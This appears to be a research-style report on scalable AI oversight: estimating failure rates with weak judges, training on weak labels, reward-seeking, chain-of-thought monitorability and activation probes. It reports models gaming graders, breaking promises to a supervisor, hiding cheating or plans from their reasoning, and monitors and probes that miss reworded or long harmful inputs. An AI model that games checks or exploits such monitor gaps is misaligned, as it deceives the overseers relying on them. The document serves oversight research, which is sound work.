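estimate = average of s̃ over the N outputs with only cheap scores + average of (s − s̃) over the n outputs with both

The correction removes the bias in the weak scores, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate those scores are. This works only if the experts label a random sample of outputs. Their reviews of flagged outputs can't replace that sample, because flagged outputs are unusually bad. A developer who wants a good measurement therefore has to move some expert time from reviewing flagged outputs to labeling random ones.

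Without the correction, a weaker model can rank stronger ones badly wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that on yes-or-no questions, a judge can even reverse the true ranking. Suppose each model correctly answers everything the judge can, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real cases are less extreme, but when Llama-3-70B served as the answer key for ten leading models on a large multiple-choice test, where it got 79% of the questions right, it still badly scrambled their ranking.

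Poor cheap scores can still make the corrected estimate imprecise. Its variance is:

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

The trusted model's scores are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term is small only if the two scores are strongly correlated. If they vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5, the corrected estimate is less precise than the experts' average alone, and the developer would do better to use that average.

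A weighted version avoids this problem:

λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × experts' own average

With λ at 0.5, the example gives 88.5%, halfway between 89% and 88%. The best λ gets closer to zero as the correlation falls, so a useless judge has almost no influence on the result. With the best λ, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as an estimate from the experts' labels alone.

### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the expert labels

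Dorner and colleagues showed that for yes-or-no scores on a random sample, no unbiased method can beat this weighted estimate. They expressed its benefit as the factor by which the cheap scores multiply the number of expert labels. If ρ is the correlation between the cheap and expert scores, this factor is at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Largest possible factor | 500 expert labels act like |
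|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 667 |
| 0.71 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2,632 |

These figures assume an unlimited supply of cheap scores. Once the developer has plenty, only a better judge or more expert labels will improve the estimate much.

The table also shows how much a good judge could save, but a judge of frontier models is rarely that good. Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model under review gets its task right. In that case, the judge's scores can at most double the effective number of expert labels.

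If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approved everything would agree with the experts on 90% of outputs, but its labels would not help identify the bad ones. A judge with 90% agreement is most useful when all its mistakes are false alarms, so that it catches every failure and wrongly flags an equal number of good outputs. Its ρ² is then 0.44, so 500 expert labels act like 900. As failures become rarer, this best case gets closer to the limit of 1,000.

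High agreement with people, which developers often cite to justify an AI judge, doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves a random 95% of its outputs. The judge agrees with the experts on about 90% of outputs, and its approval rate matches the model's true success rate. But its scores are uncorrelated with whether the outputs are correct, so using them doesn't save any expert labels.

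In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the factor was often well below two. With yes-or-no scores, it exceeded two only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Asking the judge for a probability instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged a stronger model. These models are old, but the limit is proven mathematically, so it applies equally to new ones.

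Halving the number of expert labels needed is still a useful saving. With 500 expert labels and a success rate around 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, and adding weak labels can reduce it to 1.9 points at best. That helps with tracking a model from month to month, but a developer who needed thousands of expert labels would still need at least half of them.

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes in judging than the model makes at its task. The largest possible factor is four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and twenty if it makes a tenth as many. A weak judge might be this accurate where checking an output is much easier than producing it, for instance with the help of good software tests. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each one separately can also help a little.

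### Proving that failures are rare

Developers usually want to know about failures that are much rarer than 10%. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 outputs. If it fails exactly that often, the chance that n checks all come back clean is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so experts need to check about 3,000 random outputs without finding a failure. If they find one, they need about 4,700 checks in total. A team that can afford 200 reviews a week would take 15 weeks to do 3,000 if it reviewed nothing else. It would need almost three years to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

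Weak labels help least when failures are rare. An AI judge might catch 80% of failures and have a 5% false alarm rate, similar to the auditors in the last section. As failures become rarer, its false alarms come to outnumber its correct flags, and its scores correlate less strongly with the experts'.

| True failure rate | Judge's flags that are real | ρ² | 500 expert labels act like |
|---|---|---|---|
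| 20% | 80% | 0.56 | 1,143 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.10 | 557 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 | 506 |

The saving in the first row exceeds a factor of two because this judge makes far fewer mistakes than a model that fails 20% of the time. In the last row, the judge saves the experts six checks, no matter how many outputs it labels.

### Modelling the judge's errors

Two papers from 2026 instead model the judge's errors explicitly. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. The experts label a small random sample to estimate the judge's catch rate (the share of bad outputs it flags) and its false alarm rate. The test uses these rates to estimate how many outputs the judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the limit.

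If the limit is 10% bad outputs, and the judge catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, it would flag 12.5% of the outputs of a model exactly at the limit (10% × 80% + 90% × 5%). The model being tested passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer than that on a large second sample. The required margin grows when the judge's error rates are uncertain, so a developer with few expert labels faces a stricter test. This margin keeps the chance of passing a model that is above the limit at about 5%, although that figure is less exact with small samples.

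This test can be worse than using no judge. Suppose the experts label 500 outputs, 50 of them bad, and the judge labels 10,000. The model then passes only if its estimated failure rate is below about 7.5%, whereas a test using only the expert labels would pass it below 7.8%. If the judge has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the threshold with the judge rises to 8.5%, so the judge is worth using. Feng and colleagues give an exact condition for when a judge helps, so a developer can check whether one will help before paying for a large run.

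In the paper's experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually recognised more of the good models than the paper's method did. The argument for the paper's method is that it shows the developer what is wrong with the judge. A developer who learns that the judge has a high false alarm rate can change its instructions or replace it.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They choose the values that best fit all the labels, but keep the judge's error rates within a plausible range calculated from the expert labels. When there are few expert labels, this prevents a handful of odd cases from producing an absurd estimate. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more expert labels would achieve. Treating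 outputs separately according to the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%.

Restricting to a plausible range introduces a small bias. If the range is wrong, more data may not remove the error, whereas methods without the restriction converge on the right answer as data accumulates. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. In the theoretical analysis by Shen and colleagues, at a failure rate of 1%, an error in the judge's assumed false alarm rate distorts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in its catch rate.

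Both methods assume that the experts are right, that every output either passes or fails, and that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both samples. A developer who upgrades the untrusted model can't reuse the old error rates, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Rare failures are again the hardest case. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 500 will probably contain no failures, and without any, the developer can't estimate how often the judge catches them.

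### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Measurement is difficult partly because an estimate can't be better than the information in its labels. A model in training, however, can sometimes do better than the labels it learns from, because it has already learned a great deal. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect *weak-to-strong generalization*. They trained strong models on labels from weaker models, many of them less than 90% accurate. The strong models often became more accurate than the weaker models, but they still did worse than models trained on correct labels.

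Mallen and Belrose suggest why such training can work. After training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions, a model often answers new questions on unrelated subjects correctly. It can't have learned those answers from the examples. It more likely learned them during its original training on vast amounts of text, and the examples only taught it to give correct answers. Labels that are mostly right may be good enough for that.

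This works best when the teacher's mistakes are random. If a trusted model mislabels a random tenth of code changes, a strong student has no simple rule for copying those mistakes. If the trusted model instead approves every change with a particular kind of security hole, the student can easily learn that such holes are acceptable. More labels from the same teacher will reinforce this error, so the developer needs reliable labels to correct it.

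### How to divide a labelling budget

How many reliable labels to buy depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off in 2024. They used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to produce weak labels, then trained a student model, Llama-3 8B, first on those labels and then on reliable ones. The table shows the best mixture when a weak label costs a tenth as much as a reliable one, with results averaged over three question-answering tasks.

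| Budget (price of one reliable label = 1) | Best share of weak labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a small budget, the student still has a lot to learn about the task, so ten weak labels help it more than one reliable label. After enough weak labels it stops improving, and the money is better spent on reliable ones. With a large budget, the developer can afford enough reliable labels to teach the whole task and doesn't need weak ones. In the middle row, 90% of the labels are weak, but they are so cheap that about half of the money still goes to reliable ones.

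Mixing reliable and weak labels helped less when the weak labels were better, because the student could learn more from weak labels alone. Larger students needed fewer labels of both kinds. On a broad multiple-choice test, between 256 and 1,024 reliable labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but not consistently enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 reliable labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. If this holds for current frontier models, a developer may need few expert labels to train a model to do a task it is already capable of.

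Choosing which examples the experts label may also help. Mallen and Belrose gave the experts the examples on which the student was least certain after training on weak labels. With a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. This method also delays training, because the experts can't start until the first stage has finished.

The researchers couldn't test methods for reaching accuracy above 99%, the range that matters most for safety, because their datasets weren't reliable enough to measure it. They suggest that reliable labels might matter more in that range, because they could settle unusual cases, or less, if the model already has a clear idea of the right answer.

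### Learning when to believe the teacher

Instead of buying more reliable labels, a developer could use the ones it has to find out which weak labels to believe. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this in four steps:

1. The weak teacher answers questions for which correct answers are available.
2. A small neural network learns to predict from the teacher's internal state, at the end of each answer, whether the answer is right.
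3. The teacher labels a new set of questions, and the network gives each label a trust score.
4. The strong student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The network takes the weak model's internals as input, so the method works even if the developer has no access to the strong model's internals. It also adds little computation, because the weak model has to produce the labels anyway. When the weak model was a small Qwen model, the network scored a random correct label higher than a random wrong one about 92% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

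The table shows some of the results for students much larger than their teachers, as percentages of correct answers. The students in each row trained on the same number of labels, and the researchers picked the unfiltered labels at random.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student, unfiltered weak labels | Student, filtered weak labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
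| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The most encouraging result is in the first row, where the student scored 73.8% before any training. Unfiltered weak labels barely improved that score, whereas filtered ones gave the student 96% of the improvement available from correct labels. In maths, filtering added less than a point because the unfiltered labels already worked well. To check that the results weren't specific to Qwen models, the researchers also trained a Llama model on a Gemma model's maths answers. Unfiltered labels made the Llama model worse, but filtered ones gave it 92% of the possible improvement.

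In the third row, the student did better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones, mostly because the two students trained on different puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The few labels that disagreed with the official solution did little harm, partly because many of them were also good moves.

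The method can also fail badly. In the last row, the filter used a different teacher, and the student got only 76% of the benefit of correct labels. A student with 7 billion parameters did about as poorly, at 78%. The network also needs labelled examples from a similar task. A network trained on chess puzzles was almost useless on general-knowledge questions, where it ranked a correct label above a wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

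Training can also require many reliable labels. For general knowledge, the network learned from a dataset of around 100,000 labelled questions. In a separate test on chess, it ranked labels correctly 84% of the time after 1,000 examples and 96% after 50,000. A developer can find plenty of labelled maths problems, but no similar collection exists for new kinds of misconduct by agents. Paying experts to label enough examples of such misconduct to train the filter could use up the budget it was supposed to save.

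A developer also has to decide how high a trust score must be to keep a weak label. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small labelled sample from the new task and choosing the lowest threshold at which the share of wrong labels, plus a margin for chance, is acceptable. For example, if 3% of 500 sampled labels above a threshold are wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 8.5%. In one test with a 10% limit on wrong labels, this rule kept 16% of the weak labels.

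In chess, the filter tended to keep easier puzzles, as expected, since a weak teacher is more often right about them. In oversight, the filter may therefore discard the hard cases where a student most needs guidance. A developer could send some of the discarded cases to the experts, whose labels would help more there than on cases the teacher already handles well.

### When a model learns to please its grader

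All of these students learned from fixed sets of labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sometimes rewards bad work, the model may learn to produce it. This happened in the maths experiments on debate training when the weak judge had no critic.

A behaviour can spread even if it is rare at first and gives only a slight advantage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's initial frequency and how much better than average it scored together predicted how it would change during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the grader in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of it doing so by 5%. After about 94 rounds, it will exploit the flaw in half of its attempts. A developer who looked for the behaviour only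 before training could easily have dismissed it.

The model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Unlike a trick that works in only one coding exercise, this strategy can raise the score on almost any task. *Physics of RL* finds, in a simple mathematical model, that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Varied training is also the usual remedy for narrow bad habits, so using it to fix them may encourage reward-seeking.

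Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader is right, a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. If each copy's behaviour shifts toward what it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the developer's.

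The documents had to describe both parties' preferences, because when they described only one party's, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

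They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices between users and the developer's leadership changed much less, so the later versions weren't simply absorbing the documents better. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

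The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to complete the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model looks more honest than the early version when the late version believes the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest otherwise. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have concluded that training had made it more honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

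Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that some unnoticed feature of the invented documents could have favoured one party. They also measured the effect mainly in coding, where companies train models most heavily, and on models without the safety training that a released model would receive. But safety training might not solve the problem. If a developer trains a reward-seeking model against a misbehaviour, the model may learn only that this particular grader penalises that behaviour.

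Suppose a trusted model grades every output in training and experts regrade a random 1%. Whenever the trusted model makes a mistake that the untrusted model can exploit, training rewards the exploit about 99 times for each time an expert corrects it. The experts will do more good if they concentrate on outputs with unusually high scores, since exploiting a flaw in the grader produces high scores. When they find a flaw, the developer can fix the grader itself, so that one expensive check improves the grading of every later output. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that changes to the reward accurately predicted how much misbehaviour would fall.

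The cases that experts grade should also look like the rest. Otherwise a reward-seeking model could learn to satisfy the experts on the kinds of cases they usually grade and the trusted model everywhere else.

### Cheap errors and disastrous ones

Sparse reliable labels work well when errors are fairly common and each one does little harm. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 small code changes a week, 10% of them have minor faults, and experts label a random 1%. The experts will see about 10 faults a week, which is enough to estimate the fault rate and find the common causes. Other faults get through, but later tests catch many of them and engineers can fix the rest. The weak labels can be wrong quite often without much harm, because the developer cares about the average quality of the changes.

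Suppose the agent discovers a shortcut that raises its score by 0.02 each time but wipes out a customer's data once in every 1,000 uses. Experts label 1% of outputs, so they will see a harmful use about once in every 100,000 uses. By then the shortcut will have destroyed the data of about 100 customers and earned the agent 2,000 points. The developer could set a penalty of more than 2,000 points, but training can't apply it until an expert sees a harmful case. Some common training methods also rescale scores within each group of attempts, which would weaken a penalty that large.

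Better average accuracy doesn't solve this problem either. An agent that is right 99% of the time still makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions, and a single irreversible one can matter far more than the other 99. Even if experts checked 3,000 actions and found no irreversible errors, that would show only that such errors probably occur less than once in 1,000 actions, so this agent could still make almost ten a week.

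To get training examples of dangerous actions without waiting for real disasters, a developer can simulate many disasters and have experts label them. But a model that recognises the simulations may learn to be careful only in them. The developer therefore still needs to check real irreversible actions before the model carries them out, however good its average record is.

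## Making the stronger system easier to inspect

A check before an irreversible action has to be quick, and the checker is usually weaker than the agent it checks. A developer can help by giving the checker more to look at. For example, an agent might write a program that works only for the inputs in its tests. A checker that sees just the program has to work out from the code that it would fail on other inputs. If the checker can also read the agent's chain of thought, it may find a remark that the general problem is hard and that returning the expected answers will do. Recognising that remark as a plan to cheat takes much less ability than finding the cheat in the code.

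AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability improves when checkers get better or when systems leave clearer evidence. Apart from an agent's actions, the main evidence is its reasoning text and internal numerical states.

### Why reasoning text helps a weaker checker

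OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to be informative. Training rewards good final answers and so favours reasoning that helps the model reach them, which means the steps that matter tend to appear in the text. OpenAI also tries not to reward or punish the model for what it writes in its reasoning, so training is less likely to teach the model to hide anything.

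A weaker checker can follow a model's written reasoning even when it skips steps, as long as the checker can fill them in. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any checker that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. The stronger the model, the more steps it could skip that a weaker checker can't fill in.

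OpenAI tested how much monitors learn from reasoning with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They were of three kinds:

- In intervention evaluations, researchers changed something about the task, such as adding a hint, and asked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer.
- In process evaluations, a task had only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems solve, and the monitor had to work out which one the model had used.
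- In outcome-property evaluations, the researchers had a reliable way to tell whether an output had some property, such as cheating, and the monitor had to predict it.

The score for each evaluation, called g-mean², is the monitor's catch rate multiplied by the share of good cases it passes. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so researchers can compare tests in which misbehaviour is common with tests in which it is rare. But even a monitor with a high score can raise too many false alarms when bad outputs are rare, as in the earlier examples.

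In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the agent's chain of thought than with only its actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Stronger monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. When the agent was OpenAI's o4-mini, extra reasoning helped monitors more if they could see the agent's chain of thought. A developer can therefore make up for some of a trusted model's weakness by giving it more time to reason, especially when it can see the agent's reasoning.

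The results varied by behaviour, and monitorability was very low in a test of whether models' reasoning revealed that they were adjusting an ethical judgement to please the user. Each evaluation covers only one property, and the models may have recognised some of the tests.

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In the Anthropic incident that Klain described, an agent mistakenly argued that nothing was real, and its argument misled the AI reviewer that read it. One precaution is to run a cheap monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and escalate any output where the verdicts differ. This doubles the cost of the cheap check.

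If a monitor's check is inconclusive, the monitor can get more text by asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". OpenAI found that this generally improved monitorability, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly the first time. It helped less when monitors saw only the agent's reply and not its reasoning about how to reply. These results are preliminary, but the method suits a small oversight budget because a developer can question the agent only about outputs that are still doubtful after the cheap check, before using an expert's time.

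### The monitorability tax

Longer reasoning is easier to monitor but takes more computation to produce. To measure this trade-off, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the initial training computation of the smallest. It then gave them all the same further training on maths, science and coding, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning.

A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the small model the *monitorability tax*.

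Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per *token* (a word or part of a word) and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. The small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 20,000 tokens to solve the same problem, for a total of 20,000 units. It leaves a much fuller record but uses twice as much computation. The developer could instead have used the extra 10,000 units to let the large model think for longer, which would have made it somewhat more capable. The tax is therefore either the extra computation needed for the same ability or the ability lost for the same computation. OpenAI found that giving up a little ability could make a model much easier to monitor.

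This comparison leaves out waiting time and the expense of checking. The small model in the example writes twenty times as much text, so even if it writes four times as fast, its user waits five times as long. The trusted checker also has to read all that text, which makes checking more expensive, but it may have fewer doubtful cases to send to an expert.

The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the rest. It also tested the models on the kinds of problems they had trained on. A small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, which would raise the tax.

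### What the text contains and what a reader can extract

A monitor can fail because the model's reasoning leaves out relevant information, or because the monitor can't use the information that is there. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate these failures mathematically in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O, and the property the monitor is looking for Y. For example, Y might be whether a program cheats on its tests.

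Their main tool is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the first thing tells you nothing about the second. I(Y; Z | X) is what the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already reveals. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

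The result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 units of information on this scale. If the reasoning carries only 0.005 units of information about whether a program cheats, reading it can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it carries none, reading it cannot improve any monitor's accuracy.

Reasoning can also say a great deal about an output without saying anything about the property of interest:

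I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output. On the right, the first term is the part that concerns the property, and the second is everything else. For example, an agent might describe in detail how it will name and arrange the parts of a program. That would make the program much more predictable, but it wouldn't help a monitor decide whether the program cheats.

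Real monitors also fall short of an ideal one. Anwar and colleagues trace this to two kinds of error. The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting, from the reasoning, what the agent will do. The *elicitation error* is its error in judging an output even when it knows what the output is. Together they limit how far the monitor's accuracy can fall below the ideal:

shortfall ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

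If the information gap is 0.005 and the elicitation error is 0.015, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points. Removing the information gap lowers this limit only to about 17 points, whereas removing the elicitation error lowers it to 10. The developer should therefore find out which error is larger before trying to fix either. A monitor with a large information gap needs examples of how this particular agent's reasoning relates to its actions, while one with a large elicitation error needs to be more capable or to have more time or clearer instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, because these models have limited ability to hide the meaning of what they write.

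An agent that monitors itself has no information gap, because it has full access to how it acts on its own reasoning, but its honesty is in doubt. Overseers who use a trusted checker for its honesty have to accept some information gap.

If a program cheats, all the evidence is in its code, so a monitor with unlimited ability could ignore the model's reasoning. A limited monitor benefits from the reasoning because the cheating is easier to find there. This is probably the greatest benefit for a weak checker, but Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover it.

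Their experiments show that a reviewer who judges a model by the clarity of its reasoning can trust it far too much. They trained small models to write code, solve maths problems and translate mathematical statements into a formal language, with an opportunity to cheat in each task. Another model then gave the reasoning two scores from 0 to 4, one for readability and one for coverage of the steps behind the answer. In coding and translation, models trained only to score well on the task got full marks for readability but only about 0.8 and 1.0, respectively, for coverage. On the maths and translation tasks, the reasoning came to hide the cheating even though training had never rewarded this.

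### Reading a model's internal states

A developer who can run a model can also read the numbers it computes. An activation probe does this cheaply, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. The simplest kind works as follows:

1. The model processes a text and produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token.
2. The probe takes the list from one layer, usually near the middle of the model.
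3. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token.
4. It combines the scores of all the tokens into one score for the text.
5. If that score is above a threshold, the probe flags the text.

If a token had only three activations, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, and the weights were 1, −2 and 4, its score would be 0.2 + 2 + 2, or 4.2. To find the weights, researchers collect texts labelled good or bad and adjust the weights until the bad texts get higher scores. A probe can be much simpler than the stronger model because it uses the results of that model's processing instead of interpreting the request itself.

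Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Very long prompts were the main difficulty. If a harmful request takes up 20 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, averaging the scores of all the tokens almost erases the request's effect. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but in such a long prompt a few harmless tokens may also score highly by chance. The best compromise was to average the scores over stretches of ten tokens and use the highest average.

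| How the probe combined token scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

These probes also differed in other ways, so the method of combining scores may not explain the whole gap. All of them were trained only on shorter prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also solved much of the problem, but cost 22 times as much. A developer should therefore test a probe on the kinds of text it will be used on, since the probe in the first row could look good if tested only on short prompts.

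### Backing up a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score, as in the earlier rule for choosing which outputs to check. The language model decided only the requests that scored between the two thresholds.

The best combination called Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of requests and made fewer errors than Flash did when it judged every request, though this gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone called Flash for only about 2% of requests, if those were of typical length. Calling Flash for more than about 8% of requests made the results worse, because it then overruled the probe in cases where the probe was usually right.

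"Fewer errors" also depends on how the researchers weighted mistakes. Since harmful requests are rare, they counted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable for a public service with a huge number of harmless users. A developer guarding against rare, disastrous actions would weight misses more heavily, and might then have to call the language model far more often.

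The probe did worst where the harm was less obvious. It missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. When harmful requests had been reworded to look innocent, it missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. In both cases, the probe can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the conversation is never sent to the language model. However, it wrongly flagged only 7% of legitimate short questions about security, compared with 14% for Flash.

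All of this concerned user requests, before the model had done anything. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could detect an agent's own misconduct. That would be harder in at least one way, because nobody has thousands of confirmed examples of a frontier agent deliberately deceiving its developer, whereas experts can write thousands of examples of harmful requests. Gorbett and colleagues also found that probes make many of the same errors as one another, so adding more of them is no substitute for a language model or an expert.

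### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

Reasoning text became useful for oversight largely as a by-product of training models to solve problems, so later changes in training could make it less useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

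OpenAI's results that December were fairly reassuring. Across two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. One test for deliberate underperformance seemed to show a decline late in training, but Guan and colleagues later traced it to a statistical mistake.

The test compared 30 attempts made with a prompt that encouraged underperformance to 30 made without it. Even when the prompt has no effect, chance makes it look effective about half the time, and the monitor then appears to miss misbehaviour that never happened. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the prompt had an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. With this correction, too few valid cases remained late in training to report a score.

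A year later, the outlook was worse. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's findings from testing frontier models before release. Many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. Newer models could solve harder problems without written reasoning, as discussed earlier, and were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技. In a simulation, monitors that read only actions missed a larger share of recent models' rule-breaking than of earlier models', though they caught nearly all of the most complex attempts. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

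OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Since developers will probably keep doing all of this, OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve.

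These findings don't directly contradict the ones from 2025. OpenAI's earlier evaluations measured whether monitors could predict what models did, mostly when the models hadn't been told to hide anything. Many of the later tests measured what models could hide, or what they could do without writing out their reasoning. A model may be able to do these things but rarely do them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. AISI's tests of such omissions also relied on explicit instructions, and its report has no figures on how often models leave information out in ordinary use.

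How much the trend matters therefore depends on which kind of misbehaviour a developer is worried about. An agent that oversteps while trying to be helpful often has no reason to hide its plan, so its reasoning should stay informative for longer. But an agent that wanted to deceive its developer would hide its plans as well as it could. If a developer can't rule this out, harmless-looking reasoning from a model that is able to hide its plans is weak evidence of good behaviour.

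Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out that models may also be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. Suppose an old agent misbehaves in 2% of tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the cases, so misbehaviour goes undetected in 0.4% of tasks. If a new agent misbehaves in only 0.5% of tasks but the monitor catches just 40% of the cases, the undetected share falls to 0.3%, which makes the new agent slightly safer to use. But the developer can't rely on such a weak monitor to tell whether the misbehaviour rate is 0.5% or 3%, so it has to spend more of the oversight budget on random audits.

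### Choosing designs that stay readable

Developers have some control over this trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in an issue brief that a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It treats readability as one consideration among many. For example, some safety methods may require training on the reasoning itself, and could be worthwhile even if they made the reasoning less informative.

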